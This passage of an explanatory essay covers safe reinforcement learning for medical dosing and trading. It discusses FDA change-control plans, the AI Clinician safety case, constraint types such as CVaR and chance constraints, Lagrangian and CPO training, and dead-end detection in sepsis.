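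FDA explicitly allows a plan to include changes that software makes automatically, which it calls "continuous learning". But a plan cannot permit unlimited learning. According to the FDA Law Blog (2025), the agency recommends a limited number of changes, specific enough to test, and will reject a plan from a manufacturer that has failed to follow the rules on design changes. RAPS (2024), a professional body for regulatory specialists, reported that changing the plan requires another submission.

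FDA also prevents a series of small updates from shifting the benchmark for new devices without another review. Many devices reach the American market after their makers show that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. If that existing device has changed under a plan, the RAPS report explains, the comparison must use the version before those changes. The updated version can serve as a benchmark only after FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

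These plans work best when a developer can test each update on cases with known answers. For example, a developer can test an image classifier on a thousand scans that specialists have already labelled. A dosing policy is harder to test this way because the new version may recommend doses that the patients in the records never received. The developer then has to estimate what those doses would have done, so a preset threshold is reliable only if the estimation method is.

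Learning during use can also reinforce a system's existing recommendations, because once clinicians follow its advice, new records partly reflect that advice. The AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems that keep learning to reduce this feedback as far as possible when it leads to biased outputs. The Act also has its own version of the American plan, under which changes that the provider specified at the initial assessment do not count as a substantial modification.

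Adaptation is easier to approve when a controller can adjust only one number, such as a patient's sensitivity to insulin, within a fixed range. The manufacturer can test the controller across that whole range before sale and treat the rule for adjusting the number as part of the fixed design. A neural network that may change any of its thousands of weights has far too many possible versions to test. The plans therefore suit scheduled retraining and this kind of narrow adaptation much better than a policy that updates itself during treatment. Generative and agentic devices raise similar questions, but FDA (2026) has so far published only a discussion paper on them, with comments due by 19 October.

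Trading firms face the same conflict internally. RTS 6 requires testing and authorisation before a substantial update, but a policy that learns from every trade changes all day, usually by tiny amounts. The firm has to decide when these changes add up to a substantial update. A sensible approach would be to let the policy learn on a copy of the live data and release a tested version every week, although the firm would then be trading on knowledge up to a week old.

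### A safety case for the AI Clinician

Regulators largely leave it to manufacturers to define "safe" in terms that can be tested. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, tried to do this for the AI Clinician, a research system that learned from hospital records to recommend fluids and vasopressors in sepsis. They used a method called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems). Its users start from the ways the whole system could hurt someone, derive requirements for the learned part, and gather evidence that it meets them.

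Doctors disagree about the best treatment for sepsis, and no simulator is good enough to explore the limits safely, so the team used expert opinion and the medical literature to define four decisions that looked plainly dangerous: giving too little or too much of each drug. The definitions use mean arterial pressure (the average blood pressure over a heartbeat) and central venous pressure (a rough guide to how full the circulation is), both measured in millimetres of mercury.

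| Hazard | Patient's condition | Unsafe decision | How often clinicians made it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Untreated low pressure | Arterial pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 15,630 of 29,089 (54%) |
| B. Too much vasopressor | Arterial pressure above 95 | The maximum dose, over 0.65 µg per kg a minute | 2,986 of 118,869 (2.5%) |
| C. Too little fluid | Arterial pressure 55 or less, venous pressure 5 or less | No fluid | 356 of 661 (54%) |
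| D. Too much fluid | Arterial pressure 75 or more, venous pressure 15 or more, over 10 litres of fluid accumulated | The maximum dose, over 240 mL an hour | 3,517 of 9,409 (37%) |

The team then compared the clinicians' recorded decisions with the AI Clinician's recommendations for the same patients, and repeated the comparison with different cut-offs for blood pressure. The AI Clinician made fewer unsafe decisions for hazards A, B and D. For C, the difference was not statistically significant. The test used the statistic

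z = (p_AI − p_human) / √(2p(1 − p)/N)

where the first two terms are the shares of unsafe decisions, p is their average and N is the number of decisions in the situation. This formula treats every decision as independent. Many of them concerned the same patient a few hours apart, so the results are probably less certain than the test suggests.

The original system received a positive reward if the patient was alive after 90 days and a negative one if not. Festor and colleagues next added a penalty of 30 points for every decision in the records that matched one of the four hazards, and retrained the system. They had found by trial and error that this penalty was enough to change the policy.

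| | Unsafe decisions, out of 984,269 | Estimated value of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 21,489 (2.18%) | 0 |
| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 (2.04%) | 99.5 |
| Retrained AI Clinician | 18,929 (1.92%) | 90 |

The retrained system made 12% fewer unsafe decisions than the clinicians, and Festor and colleagues conclude that safety improved without a substantial loss of performance. The fall from 99.5 to 90 is consistent with this, because the second figure includes the new penalties and could be lower even if just as many patients survived. But both figures are estimates from records of clinicians' decisions, not the system's. The team did not assess whether patients who received the "unsafe" treatments did worse, because that is hard to establish from the same records.

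I think the more important result is that the system still made 18,929 unsafe recommendations, 88% of the clinicians' total, even though the penalty discouraged them. Software can check every reading and dose in the four definitions, so a rule that blocked those combinations would have reduced the number to zero.

Eliminating every decision labelled unsafe may be the wrong target, though. The team found that clinicians more often left low blood pressure untreated in patients who were less sick by other measures. The clinicians may have tolerated the low reading on purpose. Some patients in the data were probably at the end of life, and others may have needed unusually high blood pressure, as some people do after bleeding around the brain. A hard block on these decisions would interfere with their care unless a clinician could override it.

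The labels can also be too easy to satisfy. After retraining, the system recommended low doses of vasopressor more often, which the team suggests may have corrected for untreated low blood pressure. Under the definition of hazard A, however, any dose avoids the penalty, even one too small to help. A stricter definition would need a minimum adequate dose for each patient, and doctors have not agreed on one.

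## What kinds of limit are there, and how are they stated?

Each of the four hazards in the AI Clinician's safety case rules out certain doses for patients in a certain condition. Limits can also apply to how fast a dose changes, how often harm occurs over a patient's whole stay, or how badly the worst-off patients fare.

In the formulas below, aₜ is the action at step t, sₜ is the state and cₜ is a cost that measures harm. C is the total cost of an episode, which might be one patient's treatment or one sale of shares. E and P are the average and the probability over all possible episodes. The thresholds are examples.

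| Kind of limit | Formula | Clinical case | Financial case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action bound | aₜ ≤ a_max | At most 10 units of insulin an hour | At most 5,000 shares in an order |
| Rate of change | −Δ ≤ aₜ − aₜ₋₁ ≤ Δ | Vasopressor dose moves by at most 0.1 µg per kg a minute at each decision | Selling speed moves by at most 1,000 shares a minute at each decision |
| State limit | sₜ in the safe set at every t | Glucose never below 70 mg/dL | Position never above $2 million |
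| Expected-cost budget | E[Σ γᵗcₜ] ≤ d | On average, at most 0.1 hours of low glucose per patient | On average, trading fees of at most 0.1% of the portfolio a month |
| Chance constraint | P(sₜ unsafe at any t) ≤ δ | At most a 1% chance of severe hypoglycaemia during a stay | At most a 0.1% chance of bankruptcy within a year |
| CVaR limit | CVaR₉₅(C) ≤ d | The worst-off 5% of patients average at most two hours of low glucose | Losses on the worst 5% of days average at most $1 million |
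| Drawdown limit | (Mₜ − Wₜ)/Mₜ ≤ d, where Wₜ is the current value and Mₜ the highest so far | Kidney function at most 25% below the patient's best reading | Account at most 20% below its peak |
| No worse than current practice | J(π) ≥ J(π_b) − ε, where J is average performance and π_b the behaviour policy | Survival at most one percentage point below usual care | Execution cost no higher than with the firm's present algorithm |

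### Limits at every step

Action bounds are the easiest limits to enforce, because the system controls its own actions. A limit on the rate of change also requires the previous action, but nothing more, and it prevents large jumps between values that a simple cap would allow. *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare* (Fang, Liu and Gong, 2024) tested DDPG, an algorithm that other researchers had used for sepsis. Its recommended vasopressor dose jumped by more than 0.75 µg/kg/min from one four-hour step to the next 21% of the time, compared with 2.45% for clinicians.

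A rate limit can also be dangerous when it slows changes in one particular direction. If a patient's glucose is falling fast, the pump should stop at once, so the limit should apply only to increases in insulin. A fund that has to leave a falling market has a similar reason to exempt some sales.

State limits are harder to meet because they depend on a body or a market. If a patient arrives with a glucose of 60 mg/dL, no policy can respect a floor of 70 from the start. A reading of 65 may also result from a dose given hours earlier. A position limit is easier to meet if the firm counts shares, since its holding changes only when it trades. If the firm counts dollars, a rising price can push a $1.9 million position over a $2 million limit without any trade.

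A cap on a total can be restated as a cap on each step. If a patient may receive at most 40 units of insulin in a day and has already received 34, the next dose can be at most six. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) prove in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the two versions are equivalent when no step can reduce the total and the system tracks the remaining allowance.

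### A budget for expected harm

Most research on safe reinforcement learning uses the *constrained Markov decision process*, which adds one or more costs to the ordinary decision problem:

maximise E[Σ γᵗrₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗcₜ] ≤ d

Wachi and colleagues attribute its popularity partly to mathematical convenience. The cost has the same form as the reward, so researchers can use the same theory and many of the same algorithms for both.

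A designer can set a separate limit on risk for each stage of treatment. *Learning Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimens Subject to Stagewise Risk Controls* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) does this for type 2 diabetes, where more intensive insulin treatment can improve long-term glucose control but cause more hypoglycaemia. The method maximises the total benefit while keeping the average risk at each stage under a threshold. It assumes that the harm at one stage depends only on the treatment given at that stage. This is plausible when stages are months apart, but it would be false for hourly insulin doses.

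Because the limit applies to an average, the best policy in theory may involve random choice. For example, a hospital that has three dosing policies and allows an average of one episode of hypoglycaemia per 100 patients might do best by choosing between policies at random.

| Policy | Average reward | Episodes per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 10 | 2 |
| Moderate | 6 | 1 |
| Cautious | 4 | 0 |

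The moderate policy averages one episode, which meets the budget, and earns 6. Choosing between the aggressive and cautious policies by coin toss for each patient also averages one episode, but earns 7. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, note that optimal policies for these problems sometimes have to be random for this reason. A clinician would struggle to explain to a patient with hypoglycaemia that the riskier treatment was chosen at random. The hospital can rule out random treatment choices, but it has to add that rule itself. In trading, randomness is less objectionable and may help conceal a large order.

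### Equal averages, unequal tails

An expected-cost budget does not distinguish between many small harms and one rare disaster if their average cost is the same. Suppose policy A has a cost of 1 in every episode, while policy B has a cost of 0 in 99% of episodes and 100 in the other 1%. Both have an expected cost of 1, so any such budget allows both or neither.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
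| Expected cost | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of a cost above 10 | 0% | 1% |
| 95% value at risk | 1 | 0 |
| 95% CVaR | 1 | 20 |

Both policies satisfy a budget of 1. But B breaks a chance constraint that allows costs above 10 in at most 0.5% of episodes.

*Value at risk*, long a standard measure in finance, is the cost that a given share of episodes does not exceed. At the 95% level it is 0 for B, because B's disaster is too rare to affect it, so B looks safer than A by this measure.

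CVaR (conditional value at risk) averages over the whole of the worst 5%. Out of 100 typical episodes under B, the worst five include one that costs 100 and four that cost nothing, for an average of 20. Textbooks often define CVaR as the average of the costs beyond the value at risk, but for B that would give 100, because it leaves out the four zeros. The general formula is

CVaR₉₅(C) = min over ν of { ν + E[max(C − ν, 0)] / 0.05 }

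For B, the minimum is at ν = 0, which gives 1/0.05 = 20. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) gives the mirror-image formula for rewards.

How much the difference between A and B matters depends on what the cost measures. A well-capitalised firm might not care whether it loses $1,000 every day or $100,000 on one day in a hundred. If the cost is hours of low blood sugar, A gives every patient one hour, while B gives one patient in a hundred more than four days, which could be fatal.

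A chance constraint suits harms that either happen or don't, such as death or bankruptcy. It doesn't measure how far a cost exceeds the threshold. If B's disaster cost 10,000 instead of 100, the probability of exceeding the threshold would still be 1%, but the CVaR would rise from 20 to 2,000.

Chance constraints over a whole episode are also difficult to optimise directly. Wachi and colleagues describe a common approach, which is to limit the expected number of unsafe steps instead. The probability of at least one unsafe step can't exceed that number. For example, if patients average at most 0.01 hours of hypoglycaemia, at most 1% of them can have an hour or more of it. This limit can be much stricter than the original constraint, though. If hypoglycaemia lasts five hours whenever it occurs, the same limit allows it in only 0.2% of patients. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement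 Learning* (2026) likewise points out that a suitable cost budget can imply a chance constraint without being equivalent to it.

The substitute fails if the budget discounts later costs. With GLUCOSE's discount factor, hypoglycaemia that was certain to happen in six hours would not breach a limit meant to keep the risk below 10%.

### Drawdown and current practice

A drawdown limit depends on the path as well as the final result. An account that goes from 100 to 130 and then to 104 has gained 4% overall, but its drawdown, the fall from its peak, is 20%. The system has to include the previous peak in its state, because an account worth 104 has much less room for losses after a peak of 130 than after a peak of 105. Prices can also fall sharply overnight, so a fund with a 20% limit has to cut its positions well before it reaches that point. Medicine has comparable measures. Doctors diagnose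 acute kidney injury partly from a rise in creatinine, a waste product in the blood, above the patient's own baseline.

A limit of "no worse than current practice" does not require agreement on an absolute threshold, which is useful for a disease such as sepsis, where doctors disagree about treatment. The margin ε corresponds to the non-inferiority margin in a clinical trial, the largest loss of benefit that the investigators would tolerate. However, current practice may be poor. A new policy that matched the clinicians in the AI Clinician study could leave very low blood pressure untreated as often as they did, which may be too often.

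The comparison also has to be fair. An execution algorithm tested in a calm month will probably have lower trading costs than one used during a crisis, even if it is the worse algorithm.

### Per step, per episode, per population

A 1% limit on hypoglycaemia for each hourly dose could let about 21% of patients have an episode within 24 hours, because the risks of separate doses add up. A 1% limit on each patient's whole first day is far stricter.

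The limit could also apply to the hospital's patients as a group. Suppose 5% of them have failing kidneys, which clear insulin slowly, and each of these patients has a 20% risk. If nobody else is at risk, the overall rate is 1% and the policy passes. The usual expected-cost budget works this way, because it averages over both the patients' starting conditions and what happens afterwards. To protect the patients with kidney failure, the hospital would need a separate limit for them.

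In trading, orders that each stay within a limit can still add up to an excessive total. Most of Knight Capital's unwanted trades, for example, would probably have passed a reasonable cap on order size.

Limits set separately for each trading desk can also fail to control the firm's combined risk. Ten desks that each have a 1% chance of a large loss on a given day will almost never all have one on the same day if their risks are independent. If they hold the same shares, the chance that they all do is close to 1%. Most patients' reactions to a dose are closer to independent, although a software fault could harm many patients at once.

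### Why a CVaR limit can change the plan

A plan is *time-consistent* if it remains the best choice as events unfold. Plans based on CVaR can be time-inconsistent. Gagne and Dayan show this with an abstract decision problem whose numbers could describe a treatment.

The treatment leads to full recovery, with a score of 2, in 90% of cases. The other 10% of patients develop a complication, and the doctor then chooses between two drugs. The safe drug always gives a score of 0. The risky drug gives a score of 1 in 90% of cases and −2 in the rest. Suppose a rule requires the worst 10% of outcomes to average at least 0.

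At the start, the worst 10% are the patients who will develop the complication. They would average 0 on the safe drug and 0.7 on the risky one, so both plans satisfy the rule. The doctor plans to use the risky drug because it gives the higher average over all patients, 1.87 against 1.80. But once a patient has the complication, the worst 10% of the remaining outcomes on the risky drug average −2. The same rule now forbids the drug the doctor had planned to give, even though nothing unforeseen has happened.

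The rule gives different answers because at the start it covers everyone who begins the treatment, but after the complication it covers only the patient who has it. Similarly, a fund with a CVaR limit on its annual loss must choose after a bad first half whether to keep to the plan it made in January or measure the worst 5% of outcomes again from July.

One solution is to commit to the original plan. In the example, this means averaging over all the outcomes after the complication instead of the worst 10%. Another is *nested CVaR*, which applies the measure at every step to the CVaR of the steps that follow. This is consistent over time but can lead to extremely cautious choices. In another of Gagne and Dayan's examples, an agent using it takes a sure loss of 4 to avoid a very remote chance of losing 5.

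Finding the best plan to commit to in advance is hard. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that a widely used way of splitting CVaR across time steps can fail to find the best policy, no matter how finely it divides the risk levels.

### Why not subtract harm from the reward?

The simplest alternative to a constraint is to replace the reward r with r − λc, where c measures harm and λ is the amount of reward subtracted per unit of harm. This fits the *reward hypothesis*, the claim that maximising the expected sum of a single number can express any goal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues set out to specify the conditions under which the claim holds, but even when it does, someone has to choose λ.

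For a dosing system, λ might set how many hours of good glucose control make up for one severe episode of hypoglycaemia. Many clinicians would refuse to choose a value, and two who did might differ by a factor of ten. Liu and colleagues object that such combined scores are often subjective and don't strictly control the risk.

*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025), a paper on deep learning in general, adds that the coefficient λ does not set the level of harm, so the designer has to train a model, measure the result, adjust λ and try again. In one experiment, which required a neural network to work with half its connections removed, this took seven training runs.

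Sometimes no value of the penalty coefficient λ selects the right policy. Of the hospital's three dosing policies, the aggressive one scores highest when the penalty is below 3 points per episode, and the cautious one scores highest when it is above 3. At exactly 3, those two tie at 4 points and the moderate policy scores 3. No value of λ would therefore select the moderate policy, even though it is the best way to meet the budget without randomising between policies.

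Ramirez and colleagues also argue that an explicit limit makes a company easier to hold accountable. If a company raises its limit from one episode per 100 patients to two, anyone can see that it has relaxed the requirement. Lowering λ from 4 to 2 has the same kind of effect, but it looks like routine tuning.

The usual reply is that a budget implies an exchange rate too. If the hospital permits lotteries, raising its budget from 1 to 1.1 episodes would increase the average reward from 7 to 7.3. If it refuses to raise the budget, it implicitly values each avoided episode at 3 points or more. Kushwaha and colleagues call λ in this setting the "price" of violating the constraint. Ramirez and colleagues accept the mathematical part of this reply for *convex* problems, in which the right coefficients would give the same solution as the constraint.

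The implied rate can also vary in ways that are hard to defend. Under the same budget, one hospital might give up 3 points of benefit per avoided episode, while another with sicker patients might give up 30. An economist would suggest moving some of the budget to the second hospital, which would gain far more benefit than the first would lose. But the second hospital's patients could fairly object that they would bear extra risk to improve the average.

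A budget still has a practical advantage, because a hospital can count episodes per 100 patients and compare the count with the promised limit. Before approving a budget, the people who set it should see how much reward the system would give up to prevent one more episode. They should also know that a budget gives the system no reason to reduce harm within the limit, even if it could prevent half the permitted episodes with almost no loss of reward. Keeping a modest penalty for each episode alongside the limit would correct this.

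### Where thresholds come from

Many medical thresholds come from clinical guidelines and published studies. For vasopressors, Fang and colleagues cite typical doses of 0.1 to 0.2 µg per kg per minute, treat doses above 0.5 as high, and cite a study linking doses above 0.75 to higher mortality. But doctors give the highest doses to the sickest patients, so high mortality at those doses does not show that the drug caused the deaths. A strict cap could withhold treatment from patients who would die without it.

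In finance, a risk committee usually decides how much the firm can afford to lose and divides that amount among its desks and strategies. These limits are clearly linked to the harm they are meant to prevent, but the division depends on estimates of how likely the desks are to lose money at the same time.

Liu and colleagues calculate two figures that can help in choosing a risk threshold. The first is the lowest average risk that any treatment rule could achieve, so no rule can meet a threshold below it. The second is the risk of the rule that considers only benefit, and a threshold above it has no effect.

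### Inferring limits from clinicians' decisions

Experienced clinicians also respect limits that nobody has written down. *Inverse constrained reinforcement learning* tries to recover these limits from their decisions. If experts repeatedly pass up an action that would have earned more reward, the method infers that a constraint rules it out. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) notes that many such methods need to explore while they learn, which can be costly or unsafe. Fang and colleagues developed an offline version and tested it on sepsis, using records from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care patients. It has four steps:

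1. A neural network learns from the records to predict the clinician's next dose, the patient's next state and the reward.
2. The researchers use this network to generate treatment sequences with an unusually high target reward. They label these sequences as violations, on the assumption that a system chasing more reward than the experts obtained will break the experts' limits.
3. A second network learns a cost that is low for the recorded sequences and high for the generated ones. It takes account of the patient's history as well as the current readings.
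4. A constrained learning algorithm finds a policy that keeps the expected cost within a budget.

| | Clinicians | DDPG | Handwritten limit | Learned limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vasopressor dose above 0.75 µg per kg a minute | 2.27% | 7.44% | 0% | 0% |
| Change in dose above 0.75 µg per kg a minute | 2.45% | 21.00% | 0% | 0% |

The learned limit eliminated the large doses and sudden changes, but the highest dose the policy ever recommended was 0.11. That is near the bottom of the range that Fang and colleagues call typical, and the clinicians taken as experts sometimes gave seven times as much. The researchers say the policy is not overly conservative, but at these doses it seems likely to undertreat patients in severe shock. Two estimates of its performance from the records also conflict. It ranked best of the ten policies compared in one and worst in the other, behind a policy that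 gave no drugs.

The handwritten limit penalized vasopressor doses above 1 µg per kg a minute or more than 2,000 mL of fluid in four hours. The resulting policy almost stopped using vasopressors. Fang and colleagues blame the crude limit, which ignores differences between patients. But the limit did not penalize a dose of 0.2 µg per kg a minute, so the training method is a more likely cause.

They also found that patients with higher learned costs died more often, and took this as evidence that the cost reflects the quality of decisions. The cost could equally reflect how ill the patients were, since it also rose with lactate and an organ failure score.

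The method assumes that the recorded clinicians made the best possible decisions within the right limits. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be true. The method could learn a local habit or the effects of a drug shortage as a safety rule. A system trained on records from before the NICE-SUGAR trial might have learned tight glucose control as a safety limit, although the trial found more deaths under tight control.

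## How is a limit built into training?

Software can cap the dose after training, but a limit on expected harm is harder to enforce. Expected harm depends on everything the policy does over a patient's whole treatment, so training has to search for policies that earn a high reward while staying within the limit.

### A price that rises and falls

The *Lagrangian method* charges the system for harm and adjusts the price until the average harm matches the budget. If R(π) is the average total reward of a policy π, C(π) its average total cost and d the budget, the method combines them in one score:

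L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ(C(π) − d)

Here λ, the *Lagrange multiplier*, is the price of one unit of cost. Unlike the coefficient of an ordinary penalty, it changes during training, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it a "learned price of constraint violation". Training alternates between two steps:

1. Keep λ fixed and improve the policy, using r − λc as the reward for each action.
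2. Measure the new policy's average cost and change the price to max(0, λ + α(C(π) − d)). The price rises if the policy is over budget and falls if it is under, and α sets how fast.

Suppose a hospital has two dosing policies. The aggressive one earns 10 points per patient and causes an average of four hours of low glucose. The cautious one earns 6 points and causes one hour. The budget is an average of two hours. If λ starts at 0 and α is 0.3, training goes as follows (the term λd is the same for both policies, so the table leaves it out):

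| Round | Price λ | Aggressive: 10 − 4λ | Cautious: 6 − λ | Better policy | Hours over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 6 | Aggressive | +2 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 7.6 | 5.4 | Aggressive | +2 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 5.2 | 4.8 | Aggressive | +2 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 4.2 | Cautious | −1 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 4.0 | 4.5 | Cautious | −1 |
| 6 | 1.2 | 5.2 | 4.8 | Aggressive | +2 |

Round 6 repeats round 3, and from then on the system picks the aggressive policy in one round out of three. This share also gives the highest average reward within the limit, 7.33. If a share p of patients gets the aggressive policy, the average is 4p + (1 − p) hours, which reaches the limit of 2 when p is one third. The two policies score the same when 10 − 4λ = 6 − λ, so the right value of λ is 4/3. In the table, λ keeps moving above and below 4/3, and smaller steps would keep it closer.

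The policy from any single round is a poor choice, though, because the aggressive one causes twice the permitted harm and the cautious one causes only half of what is permitted. The mathematical guarantee therefore applies to the average over all rounds. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2025) proves for one version of the method that the averaged policies and penalties approach this balance. The proof assumes that at least one available policy stays strictly below the harm limit, and the remaining error depends on how well step 1 works. A hospital that kept only the last policy from training would not have this guarantee.

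### Which patients bear the risk

In the example, a third of the patients average four hours of low glucose and the others average one. The average across all patients is two hours, which meets the hospital's budget, even though no individual patient is expected to have two hours.

Unequal risk can arise without a lottery. The training penalty of λ points per extra hour of low glucose is the same for every patient, so the system takes extra risk wherever it earns more than λ points per extra hour. Suppose aggressive dosing earns 6 extra points in a third of the patients and only 3 in the rest, for the same three extra hours. A system that can tell the two groups apart will give aggressive dosing to everyone in the first group and nobody else. The average harm is still two hours, and the average reward rises from 7.33 to 8.

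This is easier to defend than a coin toss, as long as the points measure benefit to the patients. If they partly reflected shorter stays in intensive care, the hospital would gain from a risk that a minority of its patients bore. The hospital could give each group its own two-hour budget and multiplier, but the average reward would fall back to 7.33. A trading firm that takes more risk on some days than on others does not have a comparable problem, because it bears all the risk itself.

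### Prices that react too late

In practice, the penalty weight often lags behind changes in the policy during training. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the resulting cycle, in which the weight is too small while the policy breaks the limit, then grows too large and makes the policy overcautious. The problem gets worse when each state has its own weight, and the paper calls stable training of such weights an open challenge.

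One remedy for the swings comes from control engineering. The basic update responds only to the accumulated total of past violations of the limit. A PID controller also responds to the present error and to how quickly it is changing. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that also estimates outside disturbances and compensates for them. This reduced the swings, but the researchers tested it only in simulated environments.

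### Constrained policy optimisation

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduces a method, CPO, that tries to keep every intermediate policy within the limit or close to it, instead of waiting for a penalty weight to settle. CPO uses recent runs to estimate how a small change in the policy would affect reward and cost. It then picks the change with the largest estimated gain in reward that keeps the estimated cost within the limit and the new policy within a *trust region*, which restricts how far its action probabilities may move from the old ones. If the policy is so far over the limit that no change within the trust region would fix it, CPO ignores the reward and reduces the cost.

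Achiam and colleagues prove that the new policy's cost satisfies

C(π_new) ≤ d + √(2δ) γε/(1 − γ)²

where δ is the size of the trust region and γ the discount factor. The term ε measures how much the new policy's actions change the expected future cost in the state where they change it most. With δ at 0.01 and ε at 0.1, GLUCOSE's discount factor of 0.67 allows a cost of at most 0.09 above the budget. With a discount factor of 0.99, the same formula allows 140 above the budget. If no step costs more than 1, the discounted total can't exceed 100 under any policy, so the bound guarantees nothing over such a long horizon. It also assumes exact averages, while CPO works with estimates from samples.

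Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on simulated robots that had to run in a circle without leaving a safe area, or collect apples while avoiding bombs. CPO brought the amount of unsafe behavior almost directly to the limit. The Lagrangian method usually ended within the limit but sometimes exceeded it during training, for example when a four-legged robot was learning to run and the penalty rose too slowly. Starting with a very high penalty prevented violations in the simplest tasks but substantially reduced reward. Fixed penalties did worst. With a penalty of 1, the four-legged robot showed a huge amount of unsafe behavior, and with a penalty of 5 it never learned to earn any reward.

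*Embedding Safety into RL* (2024) reports that CPO tends to oscillate around the limit and overshoot it by a wide margin, because the cost estimates are noisy and the constraint affects the updates only when the policy is already close to the limit.

Both methods can break a limit during training. The Lagrangian penalty rises only after the policy has exceeded the limit, and CPO's estimate of an update's effect can be wrong. These violations do no harm in a simulator, but research ethics would forbid risking them on real patients.

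### Distrusting rare doses

Learning from records avoids that harm but makes cost harder to measure. The second step of the Lagrangian method needs the average cost of the new policy, but the records come from a different policy. Any error in estimating that cost affects λ. According to Chemingui and colleagues, Lagrangian methods trained on records often oscillate, or become so cautious that they earn almost no reward. Their practical algorithm chooses λ from a short list, sometimes of only two values, and does not need a separate cost estimate in each round.

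Conservative Q-learning, the method behind GLUCOSE, lowers its estimates for rare actions by adding a charge to the usual training error:

β × [log Σ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, recorded action)]

The sum runs over all possible actions, and its logarithm roughly tracks the highest estimate among them. Training reduces the penalty by lowering high estimates and raising those for the doses that clinicians gave. Suppose a dose of nine units has an estimated value of 0.3 based on a handful of cases, and a dose of three units has 0.1 based on thousands. Ordinary Q-learning would choose nine units. The penalty lowers the estimate for nine units much further because few records raise it again, so three units may then have the higher estimate.

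In theory, a large enough penalty weight β keeps the estimated value of the policy from exceeding its true value. This helps prevent overestimating the reward, but it doesn't limit harm. If clinicians often gave a dangerous dose, that dose is common in the records, so the penalty barely lowers its estimated value.

GLUCOSE is also *distributional*, meaning it learns the range of possible returns after each dose as well as their average. Desman and colleagues trained it on 5,228 patients and tested it on other patients from the same database and on patients from a separate multicentre database. Two endocrinologists worked out reference doses for ten patients from each test set.

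| | Same database (920 patients) | Other hospitals (649 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated return of GLUCOSE | 0.0 | −0.63 |
| Return of the treating clinicians | −1.29 | −1.02 |
| GLUCOSE's average distance from the reference dose | 0.90 units | 1.90 units |
| Treating clinicians' distance | 1.97 units | 2.24 units |
| Senior intensive care doctors' distance | 0.82 units | 1.58 units |

The results from other hospitals are more reliable, because Desman and colleagues trained 200 models and kept the one that did best on the first test set, which inflates its score there. The estimated advantage over clinicians falls from 1.29 on the first set to 0.39 on the second. The comparison with senior doctors is demanding because they could see how each patient's glucose later changed, while GLUCOSE received only the current state.

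GLUCOSE's recommended insulin doses differed most from those of the treating clinicians when glucose was around 140 mg/dL. In the first test set's most divergent cases, clinicians gave an average of 5.9 units and GLUCOSE recommended 1.8. The lower doses are consistent with a reward that penalises low readings heavily. They may also reflect missing information, because Mount Sinai's *AI-Driven Model Supports Safer and More Precise Blood Sugar Management* notes that the system has no data on nutrition. A nurse who gives six units at 140 mg/dL may know that the patient has just started tube feeding. The training does not set a maximum rate of hypoglycaemia, and clinical trials are still to come.

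### Treatments that lead to dead-ends

Records may show which treatments to avoid even when they contain too little evidence to identify the best one. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) is based on this idea. It defines a *medical dead-end* as a state from which the patient will die whatever treatment follows. Death may come hours or days later, so the decision that mattered can appear well before the record ends.

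Their method learns a value Q_D(s, a) from a very simple reward, which is −1 if the patient dies and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. Its negative, −Q_D, is then the lowest achievable probability of death after treatment a, assuming the best possible care from then on. The rule for a safe policy is

π(a|s) ≤ 1 + Q_D(s, a)

If a treatment carries an 80% risk of death even with the best later care, the policy may choose it at most 20% of the time. Fatemi and colleagues prove that a policy following this rule limits every treatment according to its chance of leading to a dead-end or immediate death.

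This rule would be far too weak for treating patients, because a doctor with a much safer option should never choose the treatment with the 80% risk. The rule can even require a bad choice. If the only two treatments have risks of 80% and 5%, the policy may use the safer one at most 95% of the time, so it must use the other at least 5% of the time. In a true dead-end every limit is zero, so no treatment satisfies the rule. Fatemi and colleagues adapted the rule from research on exploration, where a learner has to try many actions, and they intend their system to warn clinicians rather than replace them.

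The researchers tested the warnings on 19,611 sepsis patients, 1,881 of whom died. One network estimated Q_D, a second estimated the chance of reaching recovery, and the system raised a red flag when the estimates crossed set thresholds. Among test patients who died, it flagged more than 12% of the treatments given 24 hours before death, with a false positive rate of 0.6%. Survivors outnumbered patients who died by more than nine to one, so if each patient contributes one treatment, there would be about one false alarm for every two flags on patients who died.

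The proof relies on the true value of Q_D, but the system has only an estimate. It raised red flags at an estimated minimum risk of 25%, although the definition of a dead-end requires certainty, and Fatemi and colleagues warn against treating a flag as proof. Patient records cannot fully establish that a state was a dead-end either, since a patient may have died because nobody tried the treatment that would have worked. The data also count some patients as having died when staff disconnected life support or the patient asked to stop treatment. The network could therefore treat signs that doctors had stopped trying as evidence that nothing would help.

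*Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extends the method by estimating the whole distribution of outcomes. Focusing on the worse outcomes in that distribution produces earlier warnings.

### Staying where the records are

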